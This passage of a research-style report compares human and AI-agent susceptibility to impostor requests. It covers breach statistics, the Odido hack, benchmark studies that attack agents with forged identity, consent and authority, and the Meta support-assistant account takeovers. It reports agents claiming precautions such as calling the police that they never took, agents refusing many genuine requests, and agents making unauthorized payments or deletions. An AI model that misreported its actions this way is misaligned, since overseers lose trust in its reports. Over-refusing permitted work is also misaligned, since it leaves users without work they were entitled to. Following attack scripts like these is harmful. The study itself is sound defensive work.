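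The 2% is therefore a rough figure for how often employees respond to an imitation attack that reaches them by phone. It is far lower than the rates in most of the live tests, and it doesn't cover help desk technicians deciding whether to reset a password.

### A share of break-ins is not a success rate

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the break-ins the company investigated in 2025. Voice phishing was the second most common way in, at 11%, behind software flaws at 32%. Email phishing accounted for 6%, down from 14% the year before.

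These percentages exclude cases where Mandiant couldn't identify how the intruder got in. CyberScoop (2026) left out this qualification and reported that voice phishing accounted for 11% of all incidents Mandiant investigated. If Mandiant couldn't identify the entry method in a third of its cases, for example, the known voice phishing cases would be only about 7% of the total.

Some voice phishing cases may also be miscategorized, so their true share may be higher than 11%. Mandiant's category for stolen credentials, at 9%, typically includes cases in which the earliest evidence is an intruder logging in with a valid password. This could include break-ins where a technician gave out the password on the phone and nobody remembered the call.

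Even a complete count of break-ins wouldn't be enough to calculate how often staff comply, because it leaves out the calls that failed. The invented numbers below show how weakly the number of break-ins is related to the compliance rate.

| Invented year | Impostor calls | Break-ins by phone | Break-ins by other routes | Phone share of break-ins | Success rate per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
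| Starting point | 200 | 11 | 89 | 11% | 5.5% |
| Ten times as many calls, much more careful staff | 2,000 | 11 | 89 | 11% | 0.55% |
| Five times as many calls, more careful staff | 1,000 | 22 | 89 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Same calls, half as many other break-ins | 200 | 11 | 44 | 20% | 5.5% |

The share stays at 11% if criminals make ten times as many calls and staff become ten times harder to fool. It nearly doubles if criminals make five times as many calls, despite staff becoming more careful, or if companies fix their software flaws and nothing changes on the phones.

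Mandiant's figure could be 11% whether staff refuse almost every impostor or hardly any. The figure therefore wouldn't show that an AI agent that granted 11% of forged requests was as good as people. It does support the conclusion that phone calls cause a substantial part of the damage and that companies should take them seriously.

Comparing percentages from different reports is risky too. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that also investigates break-ins, reports in *Social Engineering on the Rise* that 23% of its social engineering cases involved callback or voice techniques. That is about double Mandiant's figure, but social engineering cases were only a little over a third of the total, so the share of all cases would be roughly 8%. The executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* puts *pretexting* at 6% of breaches. This is Verizon's term for attacks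 in which somebody builds a false relationship with the victim, and it includes most vishing but also some email and text message scams.

### Two calls to Odido

In February 2026, criminals stole the data of about 6.2 million people from Odido, a Dutch telecom company, after a man phoned its customer service and posed as a member of its IT staff. The hacker group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility for the theft and published the data when Odido refused to pay a ransom, according to NL Times' *Voice of fake IT employee links Dutch criminals to Odido hack* (2026). The group had demanded €1 million, according to Darroch's *Police believe Dutch gang was behind Odido mass data hack* (2026).

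In September the Dutch police described the call and released parts of a recording, in which the man says in Dutch that there is nothing to worry about. He told a customer service agent that fixing a problem required logging in to an internal system. He used so much of the company's terminology that the agent believed he was a colleague. He directed the agent to a copy of the login page, where the agent entered a username and password. The agent then gave him the verification code as well, according to Hart van Nederland's *Herken jij deze stem?* (2026).

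Of the three situations, this was a call to an employee, even though the person who complied worked in customer service. The man claimed to be a colleague, so the questions that customer service agents ask customers, such as their date of birth or account number, would not have applied to him. A call center can be very good at checking customers and still lose data this way. The verification code didn't help because the agent gave it to the same man who had the password.

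The Odido case is unusual because one of the failed calls is known. The man's first contact with customer service immediately raised the alarm, and the company warned its staff about a possible scam. The call that gave the criminals access came a day later, on February 6, according to Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026), which relied on a report by the news site NU.nl.

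This was a good response to a first call, and one that IRS staff rarely managed in 2007, but it still wasn't enough. Perhaps the warning hadn't reached the agent who took the next call, or the agent had read it but didn't connect it with a caller who seemed to be a helpful colleague. Even a warning that works on most people leaves a persistent caller with good odds. If nine agents in ten heed it, a caller who tries ten agents has a 65% chance of finding one who complies.

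An earlier account differs from the police account. Techzine's *Major hack of Dutch telco Odido was a classic case*, citing the Dutch broadcaster NOS, reported that the attackers first got customer service employees' passwords by phishing, then phoned, posing as the IT department, to get past the second login step. In that version, the attackers deceived several employees. The police have a recording, which makes their description of that call more reliable, but there may have been other calls, so the number of people deceived is uncertain even in this well-publicized case.

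### Why breaches can't supply the missing attempts

One of the two known calls to Odido succeeded, but that doesn't establish a success rate of 50%. Agents may have hung up on the man without reporting it, and the group may have phoned other companies that never found out who was calling. Waqas (2026), in *Previously Convicted Dutch Hacker Arrested in ShinyHunters Odido Probe*, reported on September 28 that police had arrested a suspect. A trial might establish how many calls the group made, although criminals have little reason to record them all.

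The public learns about failed calls mainly when another call to the same company succeeds. Odido's failed call became known only because a later one worked. If its agents had refused both times, the first call would have led to an internal warning and probably no news reports or police recording.

Studying only breached companies can make a low success rate look high. Suppose criminals call 100 companies twice each, and every call has a 10% chance of success. On average, 18 companies will be fooled once, one will be fooled twice, and 81 won't be fooled, for a total of 20 successes in 200 calls. An investigator who accurately counts every call to the 19 breached companies will find 20 successes in 38 calls, or 53%, which is more than five times the true rate.

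Breach statistics also miss some successful attacks. Odido learned of the theft only when the hackers told the company, NL Times reported in May. Thieves who used the data quietly instead of demanding a ransom might never have been counted.

Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, warns that Verizon's data leave out failed attacks and include a successful one only if somebody notices it, the record is detailed enough, and one of the organizations that supply data has it. His example is ransomware, which was present in 48% of breaches. That doesn't mean a company has a 48% chance of being hit by it. The same reasoning applies to Mandiant's 11%.

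### Who buys tests and which results get out

Simulations and penetration tests do record failures, but only at the companies that pay for them. Some of those companies may be more careful than average, since they have a security budget and have probably trained their staff. Others buy a test because they have just had a scare, and it is hard to know which group is larger. Verizon had difficulty finding phone simulations, which suggests that companies that run them are still uncommon and perhaps not typical. Keepnet describes its customers as global banks, Fortune 500 companies and smaller firms, but doesn't give the proportions.

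The buyer and the seller also choose how difficult the test is. A recorded message about a parcel will fool fewer people than a live caller who knows the name of the help desk's software. Both are reasonable tests, but if a firm combines their results into one percentage, that figure mostly reflects how many of each test it sold.

Commercial interests can push the numbers in different directions. A firm that sells penetration tests benefits from a high success rate, which shows that its callers are skilled and that clients need them. A firm that sells training benefits from a high rate before the training and a low one afterwards. In an invented example in Martin-Vegue's appendix, a hospital's click rate falls from 28% to 8% in six months, and vendors like to show similar results from real clients. Part of such a drop may have nothing to do with the training. Companies are most likely to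 buy training after an unusually bad result, which tends to be followed by a better one anyway. The second simulation may also have been easier to spot.

Clients usually keep their test reports confidential because the reports show how to break in. The public sees only what the testing firms choose to release, with the client's name removed. A call that got an administrator's password in four minutes makes a better conference talk than 30 calls in which technicians insisted on calling back. The published cases can therefore mislead readers about how often such calls succeed, even if each case is reported accurately.

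Security vendors also use the large surveys to sell their products. KnowBe4's *Voice Phishing is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* presents Mandiant's findings next to a pitch for the company's security training. But you can't tell from an incident share whether training would have kept the calls from succeeding, or whether a better identity check would have worked with the same staff. PhishingBox cites Verizon's 2% in an article that recommends its own callback simulations, although Verizon published no separate result for callback emails.

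Keepnet's position is the most delicate, because it supplied some of the data. In *2026 Verizon DBIR*, Ucar, Keepnet's founder and chief executive, presents the 40% gap as a reason for security teams to act. The company's announcement invites security managers to order an assessment and compare their staff with Verizon's figure. Verizon lists Keepnet and KnowBe4 among its many contributors but doesn't say who supplied the 35 phone campaigns. If most came from Keepnet, a new client would largely be comparing itself with Keepnet's other clients. That could still be useful if the callers' stories and the counting method were the same, but it would not be a benchmark for companies in general.

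Martin-Vegue considers a company's own history and test results the strongest evidence about its risk, ahead of what its peers report. This also applies to a company deciding whether an AI agent should take over its help desk. If its testers logged 60 calls to its technicians last year, recording the caller's story, the technician's checks and the outcome each time, those logs are more useful for that decision than Verizon's 2% or Mandiant's 11%.

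## AI agents tested with forged identity and authority

Unlike auditors who phone staff, researchers who test AI agents can repeat an attack hundreds of times without distressing anyone, and they have a log of everything the agent did. But the attack success rates they report range from under 1% to 98%, and much of that range comes from which attacks they choose and how they count successes.

Believing an impostor's claim and granting the impostor's request are separate mistakes for an agent. If the technician in the Oakes example had greeted the caller as Martin but explained that he never resets passwords by phone, he would have believed the impostor without giving him anything. A technician who resets any account on request, without asking who is calling, makes only the second mistake, but he is the one of the two who has made a false acceptance.

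Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, similarly distinguishes identity, evidence and permission in dealings between agents. An agent can send an accurate report and still ask for something its user never authorized, so the recipient has to judge each of the three separately.

### A test that the model wrote itself

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) examined almost solely whether language models believe a claim of identity. The two Purdue University researchers told each of five models that they were its developer, and all five rejected the unsupported claim. The researchers then asked each model to test them with its own questions.

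| Model | What it did when asked for a test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to write one | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Asked questions, but said the answers could show only knowledge | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Wrote questions and graded the answers | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Wrote questions and graded the answers | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Wrote questions and graded the answers | Accepted as its developer |

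Claude explained that it had nothing to check the answers against. Qwen and Mistral had nothing to check them against either, but they went ahead. Abbas and Xu gave them detailed technical answers that drew on public documentation. Qwen judged that the answers went beyond ordinary public knowledge and welcomed the supposed developer back.

The mobile carriers' question about recently dialed numbers had the same weakness, because an outsider could answer it correctly. But the carriers could check the answer against a call log, while the models could only judge whether an answer sounded right.

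The researchers then asked Qwen and Mistral whether a verified developer could get anything that an ordinary user couldn't, such as private information, extra tools or looser safety rules. The answer from both models was no. Abbas and Xu conclude that accepting a false identity and granting new permissions are separate failures.

That conclusion is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Qwen and Mistral only described how they would behave, and Hofling's study of nurses showed that people's descriptions of this kind can be unreliable. The models also had little to give away in an ordinary chat window. The evidence from Llama is slightly better because the researchers asked it for secrets, and it refused to reveal server names or access keys even after accepting them as its developer.

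An agent's mistake about someone's identity becomes more dangerous when other software relies on it. If a program saves "verified developer" to the agent's memory, and another program later uses that note to decide who may use a tool, the mistake can give an impostor access to the tool. Abbas and Xu warn about this but did not observe it.

Three out of five is not a success rate, because the researchers describe only one line of conversation per model and report no repetitions. A second attempt might have gone differently. They name no versions for ChatGPT and Claude, and Llama 3.2 dates from 2024.

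### One name in two channels

An agent with tools can act on a mistaken belief. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, file storage and control of their own virtual computers. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tested the agents, often by trying to mislead them. Each agent had an owner who gave it instructions on the chat service Discord.

In one case, an impostor changed their display name to the name of an agent's owner. This failed in one channel, but in another channel the agent accepted the impostor as its owner and began actions that only the owner should have been able to order.

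Discord users can change their display names, but their account numbers stay the same. An agent that compares account numbers can detect an impostor using someone else's display name in any channel, but one that relies on the earlier conversation may lose that protection when the impostor starts a new one. Phone impostors take advantage of the same weakness when they hang up on one representative and try another.

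The case shows that the attack can work, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and wrote up eleven representative cases, so there is no count of attempts from which to calculate a success rate. They also describe attacks that failed, including a social engineering attempt that an agent rejected. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, both released in early 2026.

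### Impostors and personal assistants

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of attempts, so it produces success rates. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, built a simulated world of more than 30 apps for banking, shopping, messaging and other everyday tasks. In it, an AI agent works as a personal assistant that can read its owner's records, contact his family and move his money.

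The attacker, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, poses as someone the owner would trust and writes to the agent. It follows a plan that usually begins with a small request, such as money for hospital parking, and builds to larger ones. It stops after five refusals in a row. The attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorized payment or gives away login details at any point in the conversation.

There are 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, at four levels of difficulty.

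| Level | What the attacker knows | What happens when the agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing | Family members and records contradict the story |
| 2 | Names and basic family details | Family members and records contradict the story |
| 3 | Detailed records, such as past payments and medical results | The agent can't reach anyone |
| 4 | Detailed records, such as past payments and medical results | Accomplices confirm the story |

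He and colleagues also gave the models 80 genuine requests, half in each language, from real contacts who would confirm them if asked. They did not give GPT-6 these requests, and they tested it on the attacks only in Chinese.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, Chinese | Attacks that succeeded, English | Genuine requests refused, Chinese | Genuine requests refused, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | – | – | – |
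| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 39.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 53.7% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek v4 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 75.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |

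Each attempt in this test is a conversation in which a persistent attacker can make up to eight requests. Making one small payment counts as much as emptying the account. The average loss per Chinese task was ¥67 for GPT-6 and ¥3,536 for Qwen3-8B, so the models differed more in how much they lost than in how often they gave in.

GPT-5.4 did much worse in English than in Chinese, while Gemini 3.1 did better. He et al. conclude that resistance to social engineering depends on language and culture. But they designed the two sets of tasks separately, so the English set may have contained stories that worked especially well on GPT-5.4. In workplace scenarios, which are the closest to calls to company staff, attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English.

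The agents had instructions to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel before acting. In the Chinese tasks, the models verified on average about 15% of the claims that needed it, and none verified as many as a third. Even the models that refused seldom checked, much like the IRS employees in 2007.

Attacks succeeded much more often at level 3 than at level 2. He and colleagues attribute this to agents losing the ability to check, which they call the primary defense. That probably contributed, but the attacker also knows far more at level 3 and makes five to eight requests instead of one to three, which gives the agent more chances to give in. Losing the ability to check also makes less difference to models that seldom check.

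Checking can even backfire at level 4. In one conversation, DeepSeek v4 used all five channels available to it, but accomplices answered every time, and the agent sent $6,550 in six payments without recognizing the attack. Calling back on a known number protects people only if the impostor doesn't control that number, which is why SIM swaps are so useful to criminals.

### Why human-written attacks worked better

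The success rate also depends heavily on whether a person or a model plans the attack. Against Qwen3-8B, a small model, the human-written Chinese tasks succeeded 84.3% of the time. When He and colleagues had three models write attack plans, the best ones, written by GPT-5.4, succeeded only 31.3% of the time.

The researchers had spent about an hour on each of their own tasks, working from real fraud cases and consulting anti-fraud specialists. Their plans started with a sum too small to worry about and tied each later request to a believable expense. The models' plans might demand 30,000 immediately. They also mentioned details that didn't exist in the owner's records, used obviously fake web addresses, and gave the impostor no emotional leverage over the agent.

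The success rate of human-written attacks rose as the attacker learned more, from 72.5% at level 1 to 94.9% at level 4. The rate for model-written attacks stayed between 12% and 35% at every level, so the models apparently made little use of the advantages of the higher levels.

The models received only the type of scenario and the difficulty level, whereas the human writers had the owner's full profile and expert advice. The gap between them therefore reflects preparation as well as skill, and doesn't show that models are poor at planning fraud. A model with the same material might have avoided inventing details.

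A company that tests its agent with scam scripts quickly written by a model could find that the agent resists two attacks in three, even though the same agent would give in to most attacks planned by a careful criminal.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. He and colleagues repeated a few sets of tasks three times to see how stable the results were. Qwen3-8B gave in 38.9% of the time on average in level 4 tasks where the agent had its own spending money, which is hard to reconcile with its 94.9% for level 4 as a whole. The researchers don't explain the difference.

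### Resisting by refusing everyone

Few of the Chinese attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, but it also refused 45% of the genuine Chinese requests and completed only 27.5%. It neither completed nor refused the rest. Twice as many attacks succeeded against Kimi 2.5, which refused no genuine requests. An owner might reasonably prefer either model, depending on how much money the agent controls. The Chinese attacks succeeded least often against GPT-6, but He and colleagues didn't test it on genuine requests, so it is unknown whether it would refuse those too.

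The researchers also added five security rules to the instructions of two models. With the rules, GPT-5.4 gave in to 0.6% of the Chinese attacks, or one in 160, but refused 55% of genuine requests. GLM-5 improved less, giving in to 36.9% of attacks, down from 61.8%. It refused 10% of genuine requests, up from none, and verified and then completed 82.5%, up from 10%. The rules mostly worked on GLM-5 by making it verify requests, while GPT-5.4, which was already refusing many requests, refused more.

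Training can reduce false acceptances with fewer refusals. He et al. trained Qwen3-8B on simulated attacks and genuine requests, rewarding it for checking and for completing legitimate requests. Its false acceptance rate fell from 84.3% to 38.8% in Chinese, and it refused 5% of genuine requests.

A refusal may also be less useful than it sounds. Many agents claimed to have taken steps they hadn't, such as calling the police, without using any tool to do so. He and colleagues counted 195 such claims by Claude Opus 4.6 in the 160 Chinese attacks. Testers who read only the conversation would have credited the agent with precautions it never took.

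*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as observers of conversations between renters and people offering housing, some of whom falsely claimed to represent an owner or company. None of the models explicitly endorsed an unsafe step, so a benchmark that counted only harmful compliance would have given all five a perfect score. But the share of scams in which a model told the renter to verify, warned them or told them to stop ranged from 0% to 96.3% across the models. The models only gave advice and could not grant anyone access.

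### Forged consent and borrowed authority

Some attackers claim to have permission instead of pretending to be someone else. Zhang and Yang (2025) compared the two approaches in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*. In their simulation, one agent holds private information about a person and another tries to get it. A language model repeatedly rewrote the attacker's instructions to make the attack more effective, and then rewrote the defender's to stop it.

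| What the attacker did | What the defender's instructions required | Leak score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | General care with private information | 3.4% |
| Claimed that the person had consented, and that the matter was urgent | General care with private information | 76.0% |
| Claimed that the person had consented, and that the matter was urgent | Confirmation from the person | 2.5% |
| Sent the confirmation itself, posing as the person | Confirmation from the person | 42.2% |
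| Sent the confirmation itself, posing as the person | Confirmation, after checking who sent it | 7.1% |

Each score comes from 100 runs, 20 in each of five scenarios. GPT-4.1 mini, a model from April 2025, played all the agents. A run scores 100% if all the private information leaks in the defender's first action, less if it leaks later or only in part, and zero if nothing leaks, so the score isn't a simple success rate. Since no run can score more than 100%, the forged consent must have worked at least partly in 76 or more of the 100 runs, and the impersonation in 43 or more.

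The attacks were less effective in 100 new scenarios, run ten times each, than in the original ones. Forged consent scored 49.4%, compared with 31.2% for a direct request. Impersonation scored up to 32.4% against agents that required confirmation and 4.9% against those that also checked the sender. The defense therefore worked well in scenarios that weren't used to develop it. In the original scenarios, impersonation was less effective against GPT-4.1, the larger version of the model, scoring 6.8%, but the attacker had practiced only against the smaller version.

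Zhang and Yang also tried the impersonation on GPT-5.1, which was operating a web browser with a real email account. It accepted the forged consent in three of five trials and flagged it as suspicious in the other two.

The impostor had sent the fake confirmation from its own email account. Most people would probably notice the wrong address, but Zhang and Yang's claim that this would never work on people is too strong. They didn't test any people, and some IRS employees complied even after a failed directory search.

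*TAMAS*, a benchmark by Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), tests claims of authority in groups of four cooperating agents. In its impersonation attacks, a harmful request comes with a claim that an administrator or someone else important wants it. The researchers tested ten models in three arrangements of the AutoGen software framework, with 50 requests per model in each. The attacks succeeded 78% of the time when one agent directed the others, 80% when the agents took fixed turns, and 82% when they passed the work to one another. Individual results ranged from 40% to 98%.

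These high rates may have little to do with authority. Agents should refuse a harmful request even if the administrator really made it, just as the nurses should have refused an overdose ordered by a real doctor. The main results also don't include the same requests without the claim of authority, so an agent that would have complied anyway counts as a victim of impersonation.

As in the human tests, one agent noted that a request to delete all of a school's quiz records might be malicious, and then deleted them. The models in TAMAS, which include GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1, are old by the standards of the field, and none is newer than 2025.

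### Calls to a simulated bank

*VAmoS Bench*, by Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), is the closest of these tests to call center work. Eleven AI voice agents took calls as Riley, a representative who can freeze, cancel or replace bank cards. Before discussing an account, Riley had to get the last four digits of a card, the customer's name, and either an address or a phone number, and compare them with the bank's records.

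The callers were also AI systems. About a third of the 100 scenarios put the agent under pressure to break a rule. Each of the 11 agents went through every scenario three times, for a total of 33 calls per scenario.

When a caller claimed a branch manager's authority to skip verification, the agents handled all 33 calls correctly. When a caller falsely claimed to have already passed verification, they handled 29 of 33 correctly. These are good results, but they cover only two scenarios, and at least five of the eleven agents ran on the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each set of 33 calls is therefore much less informative than 33 calls to independent agents, each with a different story.

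The agents did worse in scenarios that tested confidentiality, handling only 11 to 13 of 33 calls correctly. An agent might refuse to do anything for an unverified caller but still tell him which of his details was wrong, so he could correct it and call again. Some representatives in the Princeton study gave away similar hints.

As with the mobile carriers, the bank's rules limit what a correct answer shows. A criminal who had bought a customer's address and card digits would pass Riley's check, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a well-prepared impostor would succeed.

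Across all scenarios, honest and hostile, the agents handled 63.1% of 3,300 calls correctly. The remaining calls include many kinds of error, so this figure doesn't measure the rate of false refusals. Meyer and colleagues work for Veris AI, which runs the simulation platform used for the test.

### Support agents that let impostors in

In 2026, impostors took over real Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to hand them over. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that Meta had introduced the assistant in March. The breach began on April 17, according to a company filing described by Gizmodo, and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on May 31.

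By then, hackers were sharing instructions on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which the attacker disguised his location and asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent that address a code that allowed a password reset. Attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. The hackers who released the video said the method had failed on every account with a second login step.

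Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, compared the assistant to human support staff who can be talked into giving an impostor access. The comparison fits what the attackers saw, but if Meta is right to blame a bug in separate code, they didn't have to persuade the assistant of anything. Meta's system granted a permission without establishing who was asking for it. This differs from the Qwen case, in which the model accepted a false identity but granted no new permission.

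Meta turned off the tool on the day of the discovery and said on June 1 that it had fixed the problem. More users reported the next day that they had lost their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web. Some of those users may have lost their accounts earlier and only then noticed.

Other attackers can also reuse a flaw like this, which is usually not true of a representative's mistake. The hackers could share one set of instructions that worked on the assistant for any account that lacked a second login step, whereas a caller who finds one careless representative can't direct everyone else to the same person.

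Other companies' support agents have had similar weaknesses. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) describes tests by Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on emails so that AI customer service agents mistook them for requests from real customers. He also got a chatbot to send what amounted to a phishing email from its company's own address. He earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting such flaws. Heaton does not say how many attempts he made. As with Instagram, much of the problem lay in how the surrounding system checked who was asking.

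### Model generations and human comparisons

GPT-6 is the newest model in these tests, and developers have since released newer ones. Most of the other models in SEA date from 2026. The results from TAMAS and most of those from Zhang and Yang come from models at least a year older. Even the voice agents tested in 2026 relied heavily on a model from 2025.

Newer models still give in to some attacks, though the old rates may not apply to them. GPT-6 gave in to 27 of the 160 Chinese attacks and GPT-5.4 to 29. The gap was much wider when the attacker also included text that tried to override the agent's instructions, known as *prompt injection*. GPT-6 then gave in to 42.5% of attacks and GPT-5.4 to 68.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave in to only 15.6% of these, although it had given in to more of the ordinary attacks than either. How well a model resists a dishonest story therefore seems to be a poor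 guide to how well it resists hidden commands, which have no close equivalent in a call to a human.

None of these studies tested people on the same tasks. The study by He and colleagues shows that GPT-6 gave in less often than Qwen3-8B, but not whether a human assistant with the same records, instructions and callers would have done better than either.

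## Why the human rates differ so widely

The human rates available for comparison with an AI agent's range from 0% to 95%. Chance explains little of this spread. Most of it comes from whom the testers called, what they asked for and what they counted, but the tests differ in so many ways that the data support only some of the possible explanations.

*How to rob a bank. Ask nicely* (Martin, 2011) reports that in November 2010 the research firm Global Reviews made 20 calls to the call centers of each of eight Australian banks. The callers asked how to get into a girlfriend's or boyfriend's account. Staff always said at first that this was against the rules, but they became more helpful when the callers pressed. *Banks should know more about privacy and security*, a press release from Information Integrity Solutions, the consultancy that ran the study with Global Reviews, reports that no bank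 let a caller into the account, but that in half of cases the operator advised the caller to break the bank's own rules. Many operators suggested that a caller who had the partner's login details could use phone or internet banking, while admitting that they weren't supposed to recommend this.

In the UK, researchers phoned 20 financial institutions and claimed to have forgotten their passwords. Agents at nine accepted easier checks instead, such as a mother's maiden name or a landline number, according to Out-Law News' *Poor call-centre security exposes bank accounts to fraud*. Intervoice, a supplier of voice technology, commissioned the test and concluded that passwords may be obsolete in call centers.

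The table gives the year of the calls where known and otherwise the year of publication. It omits scores from the DEF CON contests because they count points rather than people.

| Source | Year | Who was called | Who the caller claimed to be | What the caller asked for | One attempt | Successes | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofling and colleagues | 1966 | Hospital nurses | An unknown doctor | An overdose for a patient | Nurse | 21 | 22 | 95% |
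| Rank and Jacobson | 1977 | Hospital nurses | A doctor they knew | An overdose for a patient | Nurse | 2 | 18 | 11% |
| TIGTA | 2001 | Tax office staff | Computer help desk | A password change | Employee contacted | 71 | 100 | 71% |
| TIGTA | 2004 | Tax office staff | Computer help desk | Username and password change | Employee contacted | 35 | 100 | 35% |
| TIGTA, reported by CBS News | 2007 | Tax office staff | Computer help desk | Username and password change | Employee contacted | 61 | 102 | 60% |
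| Aburrous, Hossain and colleagues, *Experimental Case Studies for Investigating E-Banking Phishing Techniques and Attack Strategies* | About 2010 | Bank staff | A colleague (true) with a false reason | Online banking login | Employee, over several calls | 16 | 50 | 32% |
| Information Integrity Solutions | 2010 | Call centers of eight Australian banks | The customer's partner | Access to the account | Call | 0 | Up to 160 | 0% |
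| Bullée and colleagues | 2016 | University researchers | A technician | Running unknown software | Employee who answered | 19 | 48 | 40% |
| Tu and colleagues | 2017 | University staff | Tax agency or payroll office (recording) | Part of a Social Security number | Phone dialed | 111 | 3,000 | 3.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | 2019 | Customer service at five mobile carriers | The customer | Moving a number to a new SIM card | Call | 39 | 50 | 78% |
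| The ViKing experiment | 2024 | Paid participants playing a secretary | A business partner, IT or human resources | A phone number, password or Social Security number | Participant | 124 | 240 | 52% |
| Verizon | 2026 | Employees of companies that buy simulations | Various | A click | Unclear | – | – | About 2% (median of 35 campaigns) |
| Out-Law News | Undated | Call centers of 20 UK financial institutions | A customer who forgot the password | An easier identity check | Institution | 9 | 20 | 45% |

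The two bank call center results are weaker evidence about impostors than they look. The Australian callers admitted that the account belonged to someone else, so staff had no false identity to detect. The number of attempts is also uncertain, because the 160 calls were split between this scenario and a second one about privacy complaints, and the press release doesn't give the number for each. In the UK test, a caller who got an easier question still had more to do to get into the account.

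### How much is chance?

If TIGTA had phoned a different 100 employees in 2004, it would probably not have found exactly 35 who complied. A *95% confidence interval* shows how much difference chance could make. If many auditors each drew a random sample from the same workforce and calculated an interval the same way, about 95% of those intervals would contain the workforce's true rate.

The Wilson formula is a good way to calculate the interval for a success rate. Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

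( p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

For the 2004 test, p is 0.35 and n is 100. The first two terms sum to 0.369. The square root is 0.0487, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.095. Subtracting and adding this gives 0.274 and 0.465. Dividing both by 1.038 gives an interval from 26% to 45%.

A simpler textbook formula leaves out most of these terms, but it is unreliable in small samples. In the Twente experiment, 11 employees remembered a warning from the week before, and one of them ran the software. The simpler formula's interval for this group starts below zero, while Wilson's runs from 2% to 38%.

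| Test | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office, 2001 | 71 of 100 | 61% to 79% |
| Tax office, 2004 | 35 of 100 | 26% to 45% |
| Tax office, 2007 | 61 of 102 | 50% to 69% |
| Bank colleagues | 16 of 50 | 21% to 46% |
| Twente technicians | 19 of 48 | 27% to 54% |
| Recorded message to university phones | 111 of 3,000 | 3.1% to 4.4% |
| Mobile carriers | 39 of 50 | 65% to 87% |

Verizon's rule of thumb is that if two such intervals overlap, you can't really tell which rate is higher. The rule is a little too cautious, since two rates can really differ even when their intervals barely overlap, but it works here. The tax office's intervals for 2001 and 2007 overlap substantially, so those results could easily reflect the same underlying rate, but the 2004 interval doesn't overlap with either.

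Chance could also explain why the rates differ between the bank, the Twente experiment and the 2004 tax office test. It can't explain why the carriers' rate is more than twice the bank's, or why the recorded message did so much worse than any live caller in the table of intervals.

These intervals are also too narrow for most uses. The formula assumes a random sample, which TIGTA's 2004 sample was not, and it doesn't account for an unusually persuasive caller.

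### Fifty calls, five companies

The interval of 65% to 87% for the mobile carriers is the most misleading as an estimate for call centers in general. It is calculated as if the 50 calls were independent, but the researchers made ten calls to each of five companies, and calls to the same company tended to have similar results.

After a few calls to T-Mobile, another one added little information, because its representatives asked the same questions in the same order every time. A call to a sixth carrier would have added more. If each company counts as one observation, the five rates are 100% at each of the three large carriers, 60% at Tracfone and 30% at US Mobile. The average is still 78%, but a standard 95% interval for these five numbers, capped at 100%, runs from about 38% to 100%. By this measure, the 50 calls provide only about as much information as eight calls to eight unrelated companies.

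Even the wider interval assumes that the five carriers are a random sample of call centers. They were all US phone companies selling prepaid plans, so the success rate at a bank or an airline might well fall outside the interval.

Statisticians call such groups *clusters*, and most of the other tests have them too. The three tax office tests cover one employer, and the Twente calls went to one building. Their intervals may be reasonable for that employer or building but have no clear meaning for office workers in general.

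### Which explanations have evidence behind them

The best-supported explanation for the lowest rates is that they divide successes by the number of people targeted instead of the number of conversations. Tu and colleagues had 111 successes, which is 3.7% of the phones they dialed but 43% of the 256 people who pressed a key to continue. Measured the second way, their recorded message looks about as effective as the live callers at Twente.

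The choice of denominator can also hide the effect of a cover story. Tu and colleagues sent messages in the name of the tax agency to 2,100 phones; 98 people continued, and 61 of them entered digits. They sent messages in the name of a university department to 900 phones; 158 people continued, and 87 of them entered digits. Per phone, the university story worked more than three times as well, at 9.7% against 2.9%. Among people who continued, it did slightly worse, at 55% against 62%. The familiar name apparently worked mainly by keeping people on the line, which a tester who counted only the people who continued would have missed.

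Differences in counting can't explain the rest of the spread, because the tests with live callers mostly counted people who answered, and their rates still vary widely.

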